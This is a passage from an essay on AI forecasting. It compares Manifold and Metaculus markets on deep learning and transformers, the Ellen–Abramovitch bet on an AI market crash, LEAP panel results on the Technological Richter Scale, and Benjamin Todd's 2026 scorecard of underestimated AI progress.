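The mean is so much lower because most forecasters were nearly certain about deep learning but a minority, probably a few dozen people, were very doubtful. For example, if 88% of the forecasters said 95% and the other 12% said 10%, the mean would be 84.8%.

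Opinions about the transformer are far more divided. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 51% in early February 2026 and fell to 44% by the end of the month. The sites have different users, and the dates are more than a year apart. Together, though, the forecasts suggest about an even chance that the first AGI will be a deep network other than a transformer, which fits the history of deep learning since 2012.

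Manifold's rules for that market are unusually detailed but still produce odd results. A model counts as a transformer if attention layers hold more than half the weights in the layers that combine information from different tokens. Linear attention counts as attention, so Kimi K3 would be a transformer. Recurrence and state-space layers don't count, so Nemotron 3 Nano, which combines information from different tokens mostly in Mamba-2 layers, probably wouldn't be, although state-space models and linear attention are closely related. If outsiders can't determine a model's design, the answer depends on whether its developer markets it as a transformer.

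In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 475 people, most of them academic researchers, whether scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI. About 76% thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely". This is compatible with the Metaculus forecasters' view that the first AGI will use deep learning. Yann LeCun, for example, shares that view but thinks nobody will reach AGI just by making today's models bigger.

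The survey is also weak evidence that today's methods will be replaced soon. A method can be useless for reaching AGI and still be the best way to write software or translate text for decades. The meaning of "current approaches" changes over time, too. Someone who answered in early 2025 may have been thinking of LLMs trained mainly to predict text, while the models of 2026 owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning. If those models lead to AGI, respondents on both sides of the question could claim they were right.

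### The bet on a market crash

In May 2025, Remmelt Ellen bet Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Ellen pays $5,000 if it doesn't, and Abramovitch pays $25,000 if it does. Ellen expects a crash because he thinks companies are spending too much on data centers to run products that are becoming interchangeable. Abramovitch thinks AI products have found customers who will keep paying.

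Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, defined a crash as at least two of the following:

- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's revenue from data centers is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

At these stakes, the bet is fair if the chance of a crash is 5,000/30,000, or one in six. Ellen put it at about one in four, so he expected to gain $2,500 on average (a quarter of $25,000 minus three-quarters of $5,000). Abramovitch put it at about 4%, mostly because one of the companies might collapse through fraud or internal turmoil, so he expected to gain $3,800. Eleven days later, Ellen cut his estimate to about one in eight because he found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving. He then expected to lose $1,250,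 but said he would stick to the bet.

Ellen has effectively lost the bet. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in September 2026 at a rate of about $65 billion a year, or $400 million in a little over two days. OpenAI's rate of about $50 billion a year brings in $1.6 billion in 12 days. Both companies also comfortably cleared the thresholds in 2025, so Nvidia's revenue no longer affects the outcome.

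The bet was a poor test of what Ellen believed. He expected a crash by 2029, not 2026, and thought it would most likely hit investment while subscriptions mostly held up. A commenter pointed out that this scenario wouldn't meet the bet's criteria. Ellen had suggested measures of investment, such as venture capital deals in AI, but Abramovitch wanted to avoid anything that interest rates, tariffs or the wider market could drive. They compromised on revenue, so the fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 did not affect the bet, and a much worse fall might not have either.

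One measure the two men considered but rejected, a fall in Anthropic's valuation below $30 billion, would have given the same result. The shares that seven technology companies agreed to buy in 2026 were worth nearly that much by themselves.

*The Prospect of an AI Winter*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closer to Ellen's idea of a crash. It gives a 5% chance that yearly global investment in AI will fall by at least half by 2030. It responds to William Eden, who had predicted a winter because he thought AI was too unreliable, wouldn't improve much more and wouldn't be very profitable. The 5% looks low for a fall in investment alone, given how far venture capital fell after the dot-com boom. But the internet kept growing in those years, so a fall that large wouldn't necessarily mean people had stopped wanting AI.

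### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute has twice asked how important AI will be by 2040, in the summer of 2025 and between April 20 and May 11, 2026.

The answers use the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at Level 7, for a technology of the decade. Electricity is at Level 8, for the century, and agriculture at Level 9, for the millennium. Level 10 is for a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists divide 100% among the levels, and the institute multiplies each level by its probability and adds up the results to get an expected level. The Forecasting Research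 Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two rounds, using 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times:

| Group | Expected level, 2025 | Expected level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level, though the actual changes were less uniform. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The share of experts who rated level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice moved from the technology of the decade to the technology of the century.

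In the second round, experts gave an average probability of 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. The remaining 30% went to AI being a technology of the decade or less, a substantial chance for a group that studies AI. That 30% is about the closest the survey comes to measuring belief that AI is a passing stage.

Even so, a technology can have a large impact and then disappear, as the telegraph did. The question also covers AI of every kind, so an expert who expected LLMs to be obsolete by 2030 could still choose Level 9 if they expected something better to replace them.

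The panel also gave timelines for AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available system that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all desk work, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they did agree, the median date was 2050. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050, which is lower than the date alone suggests.

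The phrase "most panelists would agree" matters, as an earlier LEAP question showed. In the panel's first report, the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that nobody had asked the experts for a probability. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute then changed the wording to say that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the best match for the state of AI. An expert who was certain that progress would be ambiguous could expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid while seeing no chance that it really would be.

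### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. By his account, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Several of the misses were large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. In the spring 2026 round of LEAP, experts expected AI to manage tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours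 for one model before the survey closed.

Todd was also too cautious. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He blames two mistakes. After AI progress sped up in 2024, he often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read low scores as if progress added a fixed number of points each year, when early progress tends to multiply the score. On that view, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

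Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. On FrontierMath, the median was 40% and the result was 40.7%, so those forecasters did far better than Todd did later. Their one big miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they were 20 points too low. The errors in both scorecards were mostly in the same direction, but Epoch's results suggest that people can predict scores on a known test fairly well a year ahead.

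Nearly all of these forecasts are about how fast AI improves, but one of Todd's claims is also about how long present methods will last. In March 2025 he argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, giving models more time to think, and better software around AI agents. That claim has held so far, and has done better than his numerical forecasts. It is some evidence against Ilya Sutskever's expectation that the present approach will level off, although Sutskever gave no date and Todd's claim has two more years to run.

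Underestimating progress may also have led people to overestimate the chance of replacement. If you expect LLMs to stall in 2026, you will expect companies to be looking for a replacement by 2027. The low prices for the transformer on Manifold in 2024 and 2025 would fit this explanation, but they could also be due to a lack of interested traders.

### How much the record can show

All the resolved forecasts about methods favored whatever was already leading or about to lead, and they were right. They resemble Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions, which succeed if nothing happens. Nobody on these platforms has yet had the chance to show that they can predict when a leading method will lose its lead.

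Finding out who is good at this would take many more questions. Suppose one forecaster always gives the leading method a 95% chance of surviving and another always gives it 85%. Each time the method survives, the result favors the first forecaster by a factor of 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12. Reaching ten to one would take 21 survivals in a row. Those 21 cases would also have to be independent, and the questions about the transformer in 2025, 2026 and 2027 are nearly the same question with different dates.

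A market's price can be misleading when its title and rules conflict, as they do in Manifold's *In 2026, will it be apparent deep learning hit a non-transient wall*. Under the creator's rules, the market resolves to "no" if there has clearly been no significant progress in 2026, and otherwise to "yes". Taken literally, its price of 21% therefore implies a 79% chance that deep learning has stalled, but the nine traders were presumably going by the title, which would make the chance 21%.

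The questions with the most forecasters tend to be about AGI, so they take a long time to resolve and only indirectly measure how long a method will last. If the first AGI arrives in 2050 and uses deep learning, Barnett's question will resolve yes even if another approach led the field throughout the 2030s. Metaculus also has a question on when the share of English-language books that mention "deep learning" will peak, and in late 2024 the community forecast December 2030. But authors could stop using the phrase because the method had failed or because it had become too ordinary to mention.

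To test the disagreement properly, a bet would need a public ranking, a date several years away and a rule, set in advance, for classifying hybrids. Frankle and Rush chose a date far enough away but set no rule for hybrids. With one, their wager would have been the best public forecast yet of how long a method lasts.
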